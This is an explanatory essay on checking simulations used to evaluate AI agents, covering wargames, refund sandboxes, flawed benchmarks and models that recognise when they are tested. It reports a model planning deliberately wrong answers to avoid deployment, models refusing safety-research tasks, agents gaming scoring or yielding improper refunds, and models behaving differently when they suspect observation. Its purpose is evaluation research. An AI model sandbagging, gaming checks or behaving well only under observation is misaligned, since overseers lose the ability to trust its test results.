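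The experiment gives good reason to worry about using these three models as advisers in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence that AI players are more warlike than people, because no human group played the same game. The people who played SIGNAL also used nuclear weapons in most of their games. The two games are too different to compare directly, but high nuclear use may partly reflect how both people and machines play when nothing real is at stake. Payne says that AI simulation is useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

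#### Standing in for a human leader

*Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), a concept paper without peer review, argues that AI can support a game but cannot replace its players when the aim is to assess or improve human decisions. This is true of training, since a model that plays in an officer's place teaches the officer nothing. For research the conclusion seems too strong, because a model that reliably decided as officers do would still be useful. But the paper also points out that two players can reach the same decision by different reasoning, so a model that matches officers in one scenario may decide differently from them in the next.

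To test whether a model can substitute for human players, the reviewer gives both the same briefings, options and time limits. The humans should match the leaders they represent in profession and experience, and they should play in teams if a cabinet would make the real decision. The reviewer writes two versions of the briefing that differ in one fact and randomly assigns the human players to them. The scenario should be unpublished, because a model may have learned from written accounts of a well-known game.

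In this invented example, Blue must decide whether to strike a Red missile base, and what changes is whether an ally lets Blue use its airfields.

| Measure | Human officers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes if the ally agrees | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Strikes if the ally refuses | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Average missiles fired in a strike | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Range of missiles fired | 5 to 60 | 18 to 22 | 6 to 55 |

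Model A's decisions don't change when the ally refuses, although the refusal halves the officers' willingness to strike. It also never fires close to 60 missiles, so it would mislead a navy deciding how many to stock. A reviewer who used only the first version and compared averages would miss both problems and think Model A was a perfect substitute. Model B is too aggressive to use for estimating how often Blue would attack. But the refusal lowers its willingness to strike by 20 points, the same as for the officers, so it is the better choice for studying how much allied support matters.

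The number of officers sampled limits what the test can show. With 100 officers for each version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their response runs from about 8 to 32 points, which is enough to reject Model A. With 20 for each version, it runs from about −8 to 48, so the reviewer could not rule out that officers also ignore the ally. Running a model more often does not narrow this interval, because the extra runs measure how much the model's answers vary rather than how much officers differ.

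If no suitable officers are available, a reviewer can use the historical record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, matches the models' possible actions to categories in a database of international crises. It then compares the models' behaviour with that of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those governments faced real stakes, unlike any group of players. But they did not have the same briefing as the models, so a difference in behaviour may come from the situation rather than the decision maker. Historical records also rarely contain two crises that differ in only one fact, so they are better for checking how often a model escalates than for checking why.

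## Checking a sandbox built to test AI agents

When an AI agent is being tested rather than standing in for a human player, the reviewer mainly has to check the simulated environment. Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. Its clerks get 95 per cent of requests right, and it will hand over the job if the agent does at least as well. The retailer builds a sandbox with a copy of its order database, a payment tool, the refund policy and a second language model that plays the customers. The agent gets 97 per cent right in the sandbox, so handing over the job is sound unless the agent's accuracy on real requests would be more than two percentage points lower.

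The checks for a wargame carry over with small changes.

| Check in a wargame | Same check in the refund sandbox | A fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score will decide | The retailer treats a test of accuracy as proof of honesty |
| Outcomes | Whether the scoring passes right results and fails wrong ones | The scoring ignores the size of the refund |
| Dynamics | Whether tools and customers respond as real ones do | The payment tool never times out |
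| Information flow | What the agent can read and infer | The order file has a column of correct answers |
| Umpire | Who or what settles doubtful results | An AI judge rules differently on a re-run |
| Players | Whether the agent is the one the retailer will use | The real agent will have wider permissions |

A single score can hide which kind of mistake an agent makes. Suppose the sandbox contains 100 refund requests, of which the retailer's policy allows 70 and forbids 30. A cautious agent refuses all 30 forbidden refunds but pays only 30 of the 70 allowed ones. A generous agent pays 60 of the allowed refunds and all 30 forbidden ones. Both score 60 per cent, but the cautious agent would bring in complaints and the generous agent would lose money. The scoring should report allowed and forbidden requests separately.

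The dynamics in a sandbox are mostly how tools and people respond to the agent. A real payment system sometimes times out after it has sent the money, and an agent that retries without checking will pay twice. If this happens once in 50 refunds, a retailer that makes 1,000 refunds a day will pay 20 customers twice every day. A sandbox whose payment tool always responds at once can't reveal this fault.

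To check information flow, the reviewer lists everything the agent can open and compares it with what a clerk sees. An answer key in a readable folder makes the test too easy, while a missing record of earlier complaints may make it too hard. The agent can also infer answers from how the designers built the test. If every dishonest customer in the sandbox has a free e-mail address and no honest one does, the agent can catch all the fraud without reading any claims.

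### Why capability and propensity need different realism

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do. To learn whether the agent can apply the refund policy, the retailer needs to give it the real tools and a set of requests that matches the real ones in difficulty and mix. The customers' names and the money can be obviously fake, provided the agent still performs as well as it can. If the scoring is sound, repeated success is good evidence that the agent can apply the policy. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a broken tool or a refusal to attempt the task could also explain it.

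A propensity evaluation tests what an agent tends to do when it is free to choose. The retailer might want to know whether the agent would pay an unauthorised refund to close a case before a deadline. Almost any agent can do this, so the difficulty of the task hardly matters. The sandbox needs to give the agent a believable reason to break the rule, something that breaking it would harm, and a proper alternative. If the policy tells the agent to ask a manager and nobody in the sandbox plays the manager, an unauthorised payment may be an artefact of the test. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

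*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The team started with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the users and makes up the replies from the tested model's tools. Without enough guidance, this language model invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies, so the team copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

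They also varied whether the research in each scenario would change the tested model itself or a different model. Comparing the two shows whether a threat to the model affects its behaviour, which a single alarming scenario could not show.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that they tried a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be noticed. Two of the models frequently refused to help with the safety research. An open refusal gives no evidence of whether the model would have done the work honestly, so a report on models' propensity for sabotage should count refusals separately.

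### Flawed tasks and flawed scoring

Most published scores for agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that let developers compare their systems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting such a score. A benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* when the scoring passes a result if and only if the agent succeeded.

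A review of ten popular benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. Some faults raised scores and others lowered them. The ten are not a random sample, so the proportion may differ among less-used benchmarks, but developers rely on these ten.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task in which nothing should change | 38% for no work |
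| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests that will grade it | Up to 100% for no work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not their layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The scoring ignores irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

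τ-bench closely resembles the refund sandbox. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks the agent's messages for any required facts. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct final state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that never replies passes.

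That silent agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on the same 50 tasks, lists two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, at 30 and 20 per cent. These agents still had some ability, because they completed some bookings and changes that a silent agent would always fail. But readers will misread every score on the list if they assume that an agent with no ability would score zero.

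Other faults in the airline tasks made agents look worse than they were. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of 13 models' attempts and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or grading. The researchers measured how often an agent would pass a task five times out of five. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each attempt would do so only about a third of the time. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

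Those averages imply that agents passed all five attempts at a discarded task less than 2 per cent of the time, although they may have passed single attempts much more often. Kirgis and colleagues started by looking for tasks that agents almost always failed, so removing what they found was bound to raise the score. They checked each task by hand, and the errors are probably real. But a search that starts from failures will tend to miss tasks that are too easy to pass.

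#### Whether anyone repaired the benchmarks

Several groups have repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version, τ-BenchVerified, which covers the airline tasks and a set of retail tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, and HAL now also offers the remaining 26 as a cleaned set. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks as τ³-bench in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated.

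An agent that does nothing may still pass after the answer key is corrected. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. If the right response is to leave the database unchanged, doing nothing may be enough to pass. Anyone who adopts a repaired version should run a do-nothing agent on it and publish its score with the others.

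Researchers have also repaired other benchmarks. Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that pairs of people independently labeled the tasks in a re-release called WebArena Verified, with good agreement. Zhu and colleagues used their own checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows that one round of repair may not be enough. Agents have to fix real software faults, and tests check their fixes. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people had vetted those tests. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research institute Epoch AI, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, covering 138 of the problems. At least 59.4 per cent of those problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training,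 and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. Those problems make up 27.6 per cent of the set, which means the audit established flaws of this kind in about 16 per cent of all the problems. It was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass problems with lenient tests. Zhu and colleagues cite separate work that looked for lenient tests and found that agents had passed without a correct fix on 5.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

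### Simulated users and real ones

The refund sandbox uses a language model to play the customers because using people is slow and expensive. To test how much the choice of model matters, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) gave the same agent, built on GPT-4o, all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

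The gap of nearly 9 points comes from only three runs with each simulator, and those runs varied enough that the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. It is also the largest of the six gaps between pairs of the four simulators, so it is more likely to be an overestimate. But the retailer had a margin of only two points, so even a much smaller gap could reverse its decision.

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customers with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person tried four tasks. The American results were as follows.

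| Tasks | Success with simulated customer | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The simulator underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. These errors partly cancelled, so the averages differed by less than 5 points, even though the typical error at a given difficulty level was about 15 points. A reviewer who compared only the averages would have thought the simulator was fairly accurate.

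Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. If the agent's true pass rate on a task is 20 per cent, it has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as one with no successes. The task would look easier on new runs, even with the same simulated customer. This selection effect explains the error on the moderate tasks less easily. The agent averaged about 68 per cent on all the retail tasks, so chance should have made tasks selected at 60 per cent look slightly easier on a second try, but they turned out much harder with people.

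The error also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's typical error was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant, but in India, Kenya and Nigeria the simulator consistently overstated the agent's performance on easy tasks.

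The simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people, but 40 per cent of those with simulators. A developer who studied the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping confused customers. The study used one agent, which is now old, in one kind of shop, so its figures won't apply directly to the retailer's agent.

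*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong and often rated the agent more generously.

Weak pushback matters for refunds because some customers will argue. Kirgis and colleagues looked at the 13 airline tasks in which the customer presses for an exception and counted how often each agent gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A retailer could find this difference only by reading the conversations or scoring such tasks separately. The customers were simulated, so real ones might be better or worse at getting an agent to give in.

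### What a cyber range leaves out

A cyber range is a sandbox of networked computers that an agent tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to measure how far agents can get through a multi-step attack. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Folkerts and others at the institute, which found that performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, and the largest budgets tested were many times the smallest.

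A range that stops the agent early may therefore greatly understate the agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight budget distorts a test of an agent's general ability to attack networks. But if the test is meant to describe one agent with one fixed budget, the limit is part of what it measures, and the question is whether a real attacker would accept the same limit.

Leaving out defenders has the opposite effect. Suppose two agents each take over every computer in an unmonitored range, so both score 100 per cent, but one needs 10 risky actions and the other needs 40. If a real security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each action, the first agent would go unnoticed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the second with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. The scores don't reflect this difference. They do support the claim that both agents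 can take over an unwatched network, which is still worrying because many small organisations have nobody watching theirs.

Failure in an undefended range can be more informative than success, by the *a fortiori* argument that Hodges allowed for bad models. An agent that can't reach the last computer when nobody opposes it won't reach it when defenders are added. But a small token budget, a missing tool or the lack of a human accomplice makes the agent's task harder, so a range with no defenders and a small budget can't show whether the agent would succeed or fail against a real network.

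Small omissions in a sandbox can also inflate agents' scores. One task in CVE-Bench required the agent to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed this task with suspicious consistency in trial runs. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server directly, because the designers had put agents and server on the same internal network with no barrier between them. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 per cent. Another task required the agent to extract data by making the database pause and timing its replies. The scoring checked only that the pause command appeared in the database's log, not that it had run, which inflated performance by 32.5 per cent.

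### Multiplying the errors

A sandbox can have faults in its tasks, its simulated users and its scoring all at once. Caban proposes a formula for their combined effect:

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ is the validity of the tasks, *V*₂ that of the simulated users and *V*₃ that of the judging, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a made-up example, a test loses 30 per cent of its validity in the tasks, 20 per cent in the simulated users and 25 per cent in the judging, so the formula gives an overall validity of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Someone who looked only at the worst figure would think the test was 70 per cent valid.

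The formula is easiest to test by treating validity as the share of tasks that no fault has spoiled. Out of 100 tasks, faulty design spoils 30, poor simulation 20 and bad judging 25. If the faults occur independently, 42 tasks remain sound. If they all affect different tasks, they spoil 75 and leave 25. If they overlap as much as possible, perhaps because unclear requests also cause errors in simulation and judging, they spoil only 30 and leave 70. On this reading, the figure of 0.42 assumes that the faults are independent, and the actual validity could be higher or lower.

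Caban also assumes independence, but expects shared faults to make matters worse. If one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, they may share a bias that isn't reflected in estimates from other tests. This is a reasonable worry about the inputs, but it doesn't show that the limit holds, because overlapping faults can also do less combined damage than separate ones.

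Caban defines *V*₁ by how closely the mix of tasks matches an ideal mix, *V*₂ by how closely results with simulated users agree with results from real ones, and *V*₃ by how well judges agree after allowing for chance, so the three quantities are not really shares of sound tasks either. An agreement score of 0.75 does not mean that 75 per cent of rulings are right, and nobody has shown that multiplying such different measures gives a meaningful result. Caban calls the formula a heuristic for this kind of reason. He argues for it by treating each validity as if it were a signal-to-noise ratio, and describes the formula as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem.

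Many benchmarks, including τ-bench, score with a fixed rule, so there is no second judge to compare against and *V*₃ is undefined. A fixed rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Caban accepts that the model doesn't yet cover this case, so he doesn't calculate a total for any of the five benchmark configurations he examines.

Even the values Caban does give depend heavily on the choice of evidence. He sets *V*₁ at 0.62 for the retail tasks in τ-bench because a do-nothing agent passes 38 per cent, but that figure is for the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the retail figure at 6 per cent, which would make *V*₁ 0.94. Multiplying by his 0.88 for simulated speakers of Standard American English then gives 0.83 instead of 0.55. Caban suggests that nobody should base an important decision on a test whose total is 0.50 or less without independent validation, so an error of this size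 could easily change whether a test needs it.

The formula's product also doesn't show whether 97 per cent is too high or too low, and faults with opposite effects may happen to cancel out, leaving the score roughly right. The formula is still a useful reminder that careful judging can't make up for bad tasks. For a decision, the retailer would do better to estimate how many points each fault adds or removes and compare the sum with its two-point margin.

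### Four practical checks

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. In the refund sandbox, it should fail every request where money is due, and its overall score is the baseline for other agents. The retailer can add other useless agents, such as one that pays every request in full and one that answers every question with the customer's whole file. Zhu and colleagues found that copying out the whole database would pass a further 2 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench. If a useless agent scores well on a group of requests, a good score on that group is weak evidence of ability.

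A known-good solution tests for the opposite fault, a task that even a capable agent would fail. A clerk, or a script that a clerk has checked, tries to complete each request using only the tools the agent will have. If the clerk can't finish, the task is impossible, and if the scoring rejects the clerk's correct answer, the scoring is wrong. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, applies this idea by building each task from a published result that people have already reproduced.

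Testing the scoring with one correct solution is not always enough, because whoever wrote the scoring probably had that solution in mind. If the policy allows either a card refund or store credit, the retailer should try both. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which suggests that this problem is common.

The third check is to change the simulator. The retailer runs the same agent against customers played by models from several developers, and then against simulated customers told to be curt, confused or stubborn. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite could reduce the largest errors. If the agent stays above 95 per cent in every version, the choice of simulator probably doesn't matter much. If it falls below that in some, the retailer needs to test it with people. Similar results across simulators can still be misleading,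 because the simulated customers may all be more patient than real ones.

Comparing the sandbox with records of real use takes the most work. Replaying old conversations isn't enough, because a recorded customer can't answer a question that the original clerk never asked. Souly and colleagues instead summarised the task in each record of their own institute's use of Claude Code, then ran those tasks again in their sandbox. Since the tasks were the same, any difference had to come largely from the surroundings. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one from the sandbox, and asked which came from a test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

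That is encouraging for ordinary coding tasks at one institute, but not for the sabotage scenarios, which the models still judged to be more like tests than real use. The judges were language models, which may miss differences that a person would notice or that change an agent's behaviour.

The retailer could use the same method with a few hundred past requests, after removing personal details. Its clerks can try to tell the real transcripts from the simulated ones and explain their choices, while analysts compare counts, such as how many customers give an order number in their first message, how many argue after a refusal and how often the payment tool times out. If 30 per cent of real customers argue and only 5 per cent of simulated ones do, the designers know to make the simulated customers argue more often. They should then run the agent again on requests they did not use to make the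 change.

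## Measuring and allowing for agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent through 1,000 sandbox cases in which breaking the rules would let it close the case before a deadline. The agent makes an unauthorised payment in 10 of them, an observed misconduct rate of 1 per cent. If it recognised most of the cases as tests and behaved well in those, it could misbehave far more often with real customers.

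### Three beliefs that change behaviour

Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief that it is being tested, and simulation awareness is its belief that its surroundings or tool results are simulated. An agent can hold either belief without the other. For example, a developer may ask an agent to practise on a dummy database without testing it, or a retailer may test an agent on the live payment system with real money. An agent that recognises a test may also believe it knows what the test measures. Each of these beliefs could make misconduct more or less likely.

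| Belief | How it could lower misconduct | How it could raise misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | The agent follows the policy because someone is checking | The agent looks for the answer key, since a test probably has one |
| The surroundings are simulated | The agent refuses to continue with a scenario it considers fake | The agent pays because no real money will move |
| The test measures a particular thing | The agent thinks it is honesty, and reports its own mistakes | The agent thinks it is speed, and skips the manager's approval |

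*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which only the third belief changed. Claude 3.7 was answering biology questions, and according to its documentation, a high score would prevent its deployment. It reasoned that it was being tested for deployment readiness and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that the real test might be whether it would cheat, and submitted the correct answers.

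An agent may refrain from misconduct because it believes a situation is fake, so its restraint doesn't show what it would do in a real one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in September 2025, describes a scenario in which the model manages a mine and learns that toxic runoff is reaching villages. The model remarked that this looked like a test and refused to go on. Anthropic, as quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, expects such refusals to be rare in real use and says it is safer for a model to doubt an outlandish situation than to play along with something harmful. That is reasonable when doubt leads to a refusal, but an agent may also damage a real system because it mistakes it for a simulated one.

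Awareness of being tested can inflate a model's score on a capability test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6's work on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, as a case of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test. In one configuration, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

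### What agents say about being tested

The simplest way to measure awareness is to search the agent's reasoning and messages for mentions of testing. In the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 study of sabotage, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3 per cent with one. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 per cent without and 17.1 per cent with. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it was unaware, because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

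Such counts can miss awareness that a model doesn't state. Li and colleagues cite work by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which models without a reasoning step mentioned testing in under 1 per cent of runs, though nothing in their behaviour suggested that they were unaware. The counts can also overstate awareness, because a model may say it could be in a test and then carry on as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues often saw this.

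A tester can instead ask the agent after each case whether it thought the case was a test. The question itself may make the agent suspect a test, and the agent may lie. It may also notice clues while answering that it missed while working, so its answer would describe a belief it did not have when it acted.

### Telling test records from real ones

Researchers can partly correct for a model's tendency to label records as tests by also asking it whether records of real use are tests. If it labels 90 per cent of tests as tests, but also 85 per cent of real conversations, it can barely distinguish the two. The usual measure of this ability is the AUC (also AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting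 as half.

Suppose a model rates how test-like six records are, from 0 to 1. It gives the three tests 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three real records 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a test and a real record, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the wording of the question adds 0.1 to every score, the order of the records doesn't change and neither does the AUC. The AUC can change if the wording affects some records more than others.

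The share of tests that the model recognises depends on its score threshold, so an AUC of 0.89 does not mean that it recognises 89 per cent of them. If it treats every record scoring above 0.5 as a test, it recognises two of the three tests and mistakes one real record for a test. If it requires a score above 0.8, it recognises only one test.

Joe Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team used 1,000 records from 61 sources and nine leading models, and found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. They chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put the same five to all the other models.

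Li and colleagues found that this choice can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they selected questions separately for each model. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 records, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the records and questions differ.

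A high AUC can come from something other than recognising a test. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real record accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. Every judge rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Agent work also makes up a larger share of their real records (145 of 333) than of their tests (98 of 413). A judge that ignored the records' content and simply called every chat a test and all agent work real would therefore have an AUC of about 0.60.

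### Separating the task from the environment

Souly and colleagues dealt with the second problem by holding the task constant. They distinguish test awareness caused by the task, such as a request to make a model less likely to resist being replaced, from test awareness caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results. They reran real coding tasks, which, together with the sabotage scenarios, let them compare three sets of records.

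| Records | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Ordinary coding | Real |
| Summarised tasks, run again | Ordinary coding | Test software |
| Sabotage scenarios | Sensitive safety research | Test software |

Models could hardly tell the rerun tasks from real use, so the software provided few clues. They still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often citing the high stakes. Most of the remaining awareness therefore seems to come from what the agent has to do, so better software can't remove it.

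The comparison is imperfect because all the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test records it had produced itself. Differences in writing style may therefore have made the judges more or less accurate.

Souly and colleagues argue that an agent's awareness of being tested need not spoil the test if the task itself causes that awareness. They reason that the agent would be just as suspicious if real users brought the same sensitive tasks, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This is sound if such tasks will look the same in deployment, but there are no real records to check that against for work that nobody yet gives to AI agents.

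### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can measure its awareness of being tested without asking it questions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded that activity in six open models as they processed 16 pairs of prompts. The researchers told each model in one prompt of a pair that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and a probe measures how far the activity for any new prompt lies along it.

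In each model, the probe at the best-performing layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the conversations from ordinary users, so the probe may have detected differences in topic or style.

The probe's scores barely predicted whether the models' outputs showed awareness of a test, as rated by a judging model. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, partly because the judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs. When about 5 per cent of outputs show any awareness, even a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. A better reason to doubt the link is that, in four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was below what random directions achieved. Adding the probe's direction during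 writing did make the models write about tests more, so it has some connection with their outputs.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) shows how much measures of test awareness can disagree about one model. Sonnet 5 voiced noticeable awareness of being tested in about 6 per cent of test records, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Yet probes and the model's own ratings both distinguished fully invented scenarios with simulated tools from real coding sessions. When invented scenarios ran on a real sandboxed computer, the ratings no longer distinguished them from real sessions. When tests were built from real sessions, the ratings still distinguished them, but the probes did not.

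Two measures have also disagreed about whether awareness of being tested is rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic found that the model voiced such awareness more than its recent predecessors did, while data from automated audits suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the audit result was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates awareness, partly because monitoring written reasoning misses thoughts that the model doesn't write down. A sponsor should therefore ask for a range of estimates rather than a single figure.

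### Correcting the observed rate

The observed rate of misconduct is a weighted average of two rates:

observed rate = *d* × rate when recognised + (1 − *d*) × rate when unrecognised

Here *d* is the share of test cases that the agent recognises. If the refund agent recognises 80 per cent of cases and never misbehaves in those, all of the observed 1 per cent misbehaviour comes from the other 20 per cent, so its misbehaviour rate when it doesn't recognise the test is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 per cent. Other assumptions give very different rates.

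| Share recognised (*d*) | Misconduct when recognised | Misconduct when unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 80% | 0% | 5% |
| 95% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 0% |

In the last row, the agent misbehaves only when it recognises a test, perhaps because it thinks no real money will move. The retailer can't tell this agent from the 5 per cent one by looking at the total. It has to sort the cases by whether the agent recognised the test and count misconduct in each group.

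*d* is the hardest number to obtain. If the agent mentions testing in 20 per cent of cases but says it is being tested in 80 per cent when asked, the true share may lie between the two, which would put the unrecognised rate between 1.25 and 5 per cent. This range depends on the agent answering honestly and behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, a finding of no misbehaviour is also weaker evidence. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on 100 of Anthropic's honeypot prompts, which tempt a model with a chance to misbehave unnoticed, but it mentioned testing more than 80 per cent of the time. It could therefore have failed to recognise at most about 20 of the prompts as tests. No misbehaviour in 20 trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for 100 trials.

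Sometimes the honest choice is to report no rate. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic explaining that it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three scenarios on which the tests were based. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model for a similar reason.

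#### Why the corrected rate is not the deployment rate

Even with a perfect estimate of the unrecognised rate, the retailer would not know how often the agent will misbehave at work, because the cases that the agent fails to recognise as tests are not a random sample. They are probably the milder and more believable ones, so the 5 per cent may apply to small refunds but be a poor guide to large ones.

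The agent will also mistake some real cases for tests. If it mistakes 30 per cent of them and behaves well in those, a 5 per cent rate of bad behaviour in unrecognised tests becomes 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 per cent in deployment.

Finally, every sandbox case presents a temptation that the agent seldom meets in real work. Suppose one real request in 1,000 presents the same temptation. If the retailer handles 1,000 requests a day and the agent makes an unauthorised payment in 5 per cent of the cases that tempt it, the retailer should expect one such payment about every 20 days. That may be tolerable for an agent that issues £30 refunds but not for one that manages a power station.

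### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can try to reduce *d* by building tests from real use. Anthropic's probes could not distinguish such tests of Sonnet 5 from the real sessions they were built from, and the institute's summarised coding tasks passed a similar check. Li and colleagues describe a related method from OpenAI, in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write a new one. But the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Even when Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages, judges could still detect which family of models had produced the original.

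The main objection is that few real records exist of the situations where they matter most. Anthropic concedes that some high-stakes situations may have no real session to copy. The retailer has records of thousands of ordinary refund requests, but perhaps none in which a manager secretly offers the agent a way round the fraud check.

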